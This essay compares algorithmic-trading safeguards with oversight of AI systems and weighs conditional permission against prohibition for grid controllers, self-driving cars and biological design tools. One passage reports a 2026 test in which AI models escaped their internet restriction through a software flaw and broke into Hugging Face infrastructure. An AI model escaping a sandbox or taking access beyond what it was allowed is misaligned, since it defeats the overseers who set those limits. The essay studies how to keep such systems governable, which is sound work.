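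In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti wants trading rules to become more like the AI Act. The paper compares the Act with Article 17(2) of MiFID II, which mainly covers what firms must tell their supervisors, and not with the limits on orders in RTS 6. Still, Azzutti thinks the trading rules need repair and is not offering them as a model for AI oversight.

*Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024), an essay on preventing an AI flash crash in financial markets, dismisses a ban as "off the table" because the industry relies so heavily on algorithms. This suggests that states may have chosen oversight simply because a ban had become too disruptive. A ban would be less disruptive where no industry depends on a system yet.

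In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the newsletter writer meelod draws on Knight Capital's failure but warns against copying particular controls. A position limit has a clear meaning for a trading program, but an AI agent may write code, search documents and contact customers, so each use needs its own limits. A supplier's update can also change the agent's behaviour after someone has approved it. meelod instead takes questions from finance, such as who owns each limit and who can stop the system.

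Nobody seems to have turned those questions into a standard. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports finding no public document that translates the duties on algorithmic trading into auditable controls on AI agents. For instance, an auditor cannot verify a kill switch until someone specifies which of the agent's connections the switch must cut and how quickly.

### Chesterman's doubts about slowing things down

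The legal scholar Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, doubts that halts and delays can solve the problems of speed. Fast systems can cause harm that authorities cannot contain, stop or detect. Information crosses borders before a court can act, trading programs act faster than the people watching them can respond, and pricing programs can raise prices together without any evidence of an agreement. Circuit breakers were introduced after the crash of 1987 to give panicking investors time to think, but a pause helps less when programs are trading, because they do not panic. Slowing everything down could also destroy the value of fast systems, and Chesterman thinks it is unsustainable as computers get faster.

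The trading record answers part of Chesterman's doubts. A pause can give buyers time to arrive even if nobody needs to calm down, as the five-second pause in May 2010 may have done. The US market access checks slowed orders but still made trading cheaper. A hard block works as fast as the program, so it does not depend on a person reacting in time. The doubts apply best to controls that do depend on human reactions, and to harm that nobody can see. For example, a limit on order size would not reveal collusion between learning programs.

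In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Brunnermeier (2026) describes a worse case, an extreme scenario to prepare for, in which AI agents learn how people think but people cannot interpret the agents' decisions. Circuit breakers and kill switches would then be "partly an illusion". Brunnermeier recommends blunter rules and separate markets that keep a human fallback. Blunt rules, such as a cap on order value, have worked well in trading because they can be applied without interpreting the program's reasons.

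### Six conditions behind the controls

Every trading order passes through systems run by the broker and the exchange, either of which can refuse it. Pre-trade limits fail without such a check, as they did for clients with unfiltered access before the SEC ended it. Many other markets have no equivalent check. IT Brew (2025) gives the example of an AI system that has a rule to order 12 months of inventory from China and searches a marketplace of vendors for the best price. The surge in demand could push prices up, and such marketplaces have no circuit breakers.

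A gate must also withstand attacks by the system behind it. Brunnermeier cites a test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models were supposed to have no direct internet access. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get it, then broke into part of the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure while looking for solutions to the test. Those models were general and skilled at hacking, whereas a program that can only trade cannot attack its broker's software. This is a reason to expect gates to hold better for narrow systems.

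Numerical limits can also contain harmful orders, because price, size and frequency are good indicators of the damage an order can do. Hard blocks and price bands fail if no such number exists, or if the number is a poor indicator of harm.

Kill switches and circuit breakers work only where stopping is safe. A firm that stops trading may miss profits or hold risks it meant to hedge, but stock markets normally close at night and at weekends, so investors are used to waiting. Where stopping is dangerous, as in some other parts of finance, a kill switch has to hand control to a substitute. Breeden asks, for example, whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyber attack, as under a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022.

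Trading losses are mostly financial, and exchanges can undo some trades. Cancellation and compensation don't work for harms that can't be undone or repaid, and fines and capital requirements are much weaker against them. Suppose a firm has $100 million and runs a system with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can lose at most $100 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on a safeguard, even one that would prevent the full $10 million of expected harm.

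Small failures in trading happen often enough to learn from. US exchanges pause trading in individual securities dozens of times a day, and each pause provides some evidence about where the price bands should be set. Without small failures, firms and regulators have to set limits and design tests largely by guesswork. Someone also has to record the failures. The International Monetary Fund linked the fall in Japanese and US shares on 5 August 2024 to algorithmic trading, but Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok point out in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that the fall is missing from AI incident databases, which rely on crowdsourced reports. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* contrasts aviation, which collects reports of near misses, with AI agents, whose failures have no shared classification.

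Finally, the operators of trading systems are identifiable and usually licensed, and they have capital to lose. If supervisors cannot tell who is running a system, they cannot inspect its controls, suspend its operator or collect a fine. An anonymous user who has downloaded a program has no licence to revoke and may have no money to pay a fine.

Regulators created some of these conditions by banning unfiltered market access, requiring tags for algorithms and extending licensing to more firms. Regulators in another field that lacks a gate or a register of operators may therefore be able to build one, but they cannot make deaths reversible.

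### What a five-second stop is worth

Knight's loss grew with time, so a stop after five seconds would have limited it to about $0.85 million instead of $460 million, assuming the average rate of loss.

Now suppose that some of the harm happens at the first act. If *F* is that immediate harm, *r* the further harm per second and *T* the number of seconds the failure would otherwise last, a stop after *t* seconds prevents this share of the total:

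share prevented = *r*(*T* − *t*) ÷ (*F* + *rT*)

The table uses Knight's 45 minutes for *T* and five seconds for *t*.

| Share of the harm done by the first act | Share prevented by a stop after five seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Half | 49.9% |
| Nine-tenths | 10.0% |
| All | 0% |

In the last case, a faster switch would not help either. Only a control that acts before the first harmful act can.

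The formula also assumes that stopping the system stops the harm. But a virus that a program helped to design can keep spreading after the developer switches the program off. If infections double every three days, one case becomes more than 1,000 within a month.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a related distinction. It reserves the company's closest monitoring for dangers in its models whose severe harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees, since harm that people can deal with after it starts needs less preparation. But he warns that mass persuasion by AI might be impossible to stop or undo once it had begun. Overseers therefore can't assume that stopping an AI late will work just because the harm is slow.

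Rules can sometimes slow harm down. Frazier describes a proposal by Albert Kyle, one of the economists who studied the flash crash, for exchanges where each order would state a maximum trading speed. If a mistaken order for $1 billion were spread evenly over a US trading day of six and a half hours, only about $214,000 would trade in the first five seconds. A slow algorithm limited the damage from Citigroup's mistaken sale in much the same way.

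### Three systems compared

| Condition | Self-driving car | Automatic grid controller | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone owns a gate that every action passes | Yes, in the car's own software | Yes, in the grid operator's control system | Only for answers, and only while the developer hosts the tool |
| Numbers can bound harmful actions | Partly: speed and distance, but not every hazard | Mostly: voltage, frequency and the load on each line | No |
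| Stopping is safe | Sometimes | Only if another controller takes over | Yes, but it cannot recall an answer |
| Losses are mostly money and partly reversible | No, because crashes injure and kill | Partly, because long blackouts can also kill | No |
| Small failures are frequent enough to learn from | Yes, for minor crashes | Yes for disturbances, no for large blackouts | No, though blocked requests provide some evidence |
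| Operators are identifiable, licensed and have capital | Mostly | Yes | Often true of developers, less often of users |

Self-driving cars can both pass and fail the five-second test, depending on whether we consider a fleet or a single car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 69 metres in five seconds, so a remote supervisor cannot save a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. Software in the car can stop in time if it reacts fast enough. If it brakes after 0.3 seconds and slows by 7 metres per second every second, the car stops after about 18 metres. If it takes a full second to react, the car needs about 28 metres and hits the pedestrian. Across a fleet, however, harm grows with time. If 2,000 cars each drive 200 miles a day and a software fault causes one serious crash every 2 million miles, the fleet averages a crash every five days, or 73 a year. Suspending the fleet after the first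 crash would prevent the rest.

Stopping a car can itself cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars that month, which it could do because the company was licensed and easy to identify. Regulators can also learn from experience, but much more slowly about deaths than about minor crashes. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet causes no more than one death per 100 million miles, a regulator would need to see about 300 million miles without a death.

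The grid controller is the most like a trading algorithm, but it is harder to stop safely. The grid operator owns the equipment, measures it constantly and can set limits on what the controller may do. But electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and disconnecting equipment to protect it can spread a failure. Suppose three power lines can carry 800 megawatts each and are each carrying 600. If the controller disconnects one to protect it, the other two have to carry 900 each. Their own protection then disconnects them too, and the whole area loses power. Similarly, automatic pauses meant to protect individual trading firms left sellers without buyers in May 2010. On 28 April 2025, Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, about 60 per cent of what the country was using, according to its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. No AI system caused that blackout, but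 it shows how little time an operator might have to intervene. A grid controller therefore needs strict limits on each action and a conventional system ready to take over, which a trading firm can usually do without.

The biological design tool never acts by itself. A researcher asks for a protein with certain properties, for example, and the tool suggests a design. Harm occurs later, in a laboratory that the developer may not know exists. The developer can filter requests if the tool runs on its own computers, but loses that control once users can download the tool. No simple numerical limit separates dangerous answers from safe ones. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests and people make 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. A trading firm whose filter missed one faulty order in 1,000 could still cap that order at $1 million, but there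 is no comparable limit on the harm from one dangerous design. The closest equivalent to an exchange is a company that makes DNA to order. Many such companies check orders for dangerous sequences, but a customer may be able to find a supplier that does not.

### The virology exception

Aguirre recognises that a system can be dangerous without being autonomous or general. Under Aguirre's usual tests, a narrow, passive system with expert knowledge of virology would be strong in only one of the three properties, intelligence, and would face light requirements. But Aguirre adds in a footnote that such a system "should probably go in a higher tier", without specifying which. It could be the tier for systems with two of the properties, which requires registration and audits, or the one above, where the authorities must approve a safety and security plan before training begins.

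The exception in the footnote is important because human involvement does not always make a system safer. It usually does in trading, where the person approving each order does not want an accident. But someone using a virology tool may intend harm. The user supplies the autonomy that the tool lacks, so a legal category based on the tool's own abilities can exclude dangerous tools.

Aguirre's proposals also have a gap. The footnote concerns licensing, while the safe harbour from strict liability is open to any system that is narrow or passive. A developer of a virology tool could therefore face stricter licensing but only ordinary liability, unless the agency refused to approve its safety case. Aguirre may not mind, since he has argued that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm. But the exception weakens the argument that a system is governable because it is narrow, since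 virology tools are as narrow as trading algorithms and the trading controls don't suit them.

### The strongest case for oversight elsewhere

Supporters of oversight can point out that markets were not governable at first, and that regulators created some of the conditions that made oversight possible. The most effective controls also required little understanding of the trading programs, so regulators can act before scientists can explain every decision an AI system makes. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes how trading firms combine controls that act within milliseconds with daily risk reviews and quarterly changes to their rules. Other industries could copy these layers even if they needed different limits.

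A ban also has victims, although they are harder to identify. In recent years, nearly 40,000 people a year have died on US roads. If self-driving cars drove a tenth of all miles and caused half as many deaths per mile as people do, there would be almost 2,000 fewer deaths a year. Nobody can know in advance whether the cars would be that safe, but a ban would prevent anyone from finding out. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks from AI. They argue that drastic interventions based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligent AI would make things worse. Their argument is about much more general systems, and it applies even more strongly to a narrow one whose actions someone can limit.

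This case is strongest for systems that already meet most of the conditions. One example is a grid controller that can adjust voltage only within a small range and has a tested replacement ready. Such a controller is in some ways easier to oversee than a trading program, because one operator can see the whole network and no competitors are running secret programs that react to it.

### The strongest case for prohibition

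The trading regime developed in response to accidents. Price bands for single shares followed the flash crash, many exchanges' kill switches followed Knight's loss, and ESMA's guidance on hard blocks followed Citigroup's mistaken sale. Waiting for an accident before adding controls is acceptable when the accident costs a firm a few hundred million dollars, but not if the first one could be an epidemic.

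The trading rules have also never had to contain a single program's failure on the scale that most worries AI developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. Knight's loss was less than half that sum, and nobody died.

Oversight may also greatly reduce a risk and still not be enough. Suppose a biological tool brings benefits worth $1 billion a year but has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that costs $10 trillion, which is an expected cost of $10 billion a year. Controls that removed 80 per cent of the risk would leave an expected cost of $2 billion a year, twice the benefit, so a ban would be the better choice. The controls would have to remove more than 90 per cent of the risk to justify the tool. Nobody could confirm from experience that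 they did, because even without controls the tool would contribute to such an epidemic only about once in 1,000 years on average.

The figures in that example are invented, and a supporter of oversight could choose others that favour permission, but the argument does not depend on exact figures. The success of trading controls gives no reason to expect oversight to work where systems can't be stopped in time, harm is permanent and failures are too rare to learn from. A ban on selling a tool does little about copies that people have already downloaded, so prohibition works best before release. Frazier's remark about trading adds a political reason to act early, since a ban becomes harder once an industry relies on the product.

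### Permission that depends on the conditions

A state could take a middle position and forbid a system until each missing condition has a substitute. The US market access rule already works this way. It permits fast access to exchanges but forbids unfiltered access.

A grid controller could gain authority in stages, based on meelod's distinction between what a system may propose, prepare, execute with approval or never do. It would begin by recommending settings to human operators. It could later make small adjustments by itself, after the operator had shown that a conventional controller could take over safely. Disconnecting a major line might always require confirmation from a separate system. For a biological tool, the state could require the developer to host it, admit only identified researchers and keep records of what they ask. It could also require DNA suppliers to check every order.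 None of these measures makes harm reversible, so the state might still refuse permission for the most dangerous abilities.

Aguirre proposes that developers of systems that act on their own should guarantee limits on what those systems can do. Each guarantee should include the probability that it will fail and a reason to believe that number. Engineers can often provide both for a grid component that has failed many times in tests, but an estimate of the chance that someone will misuse a virology tool would depend mostly on guesses about people's intentions.

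OpenAI applies a version of conditional permission to its own models. If a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training in creating a known biological threat, the company requires safeguards before releasing it. If a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Both thresholds take effect before any accident, whereas the trading rules often took effect only after one.

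But OpenAI writes the thresholds, and its leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, overseen by a board committee. Merrill Lynch also set and reviewed its own limits, and the SEC did not find that they were far too high until after repeated market disruptions. If the first failure of a biological tool could be catastrophic, someone other than the developer has to check the thresholds before release.
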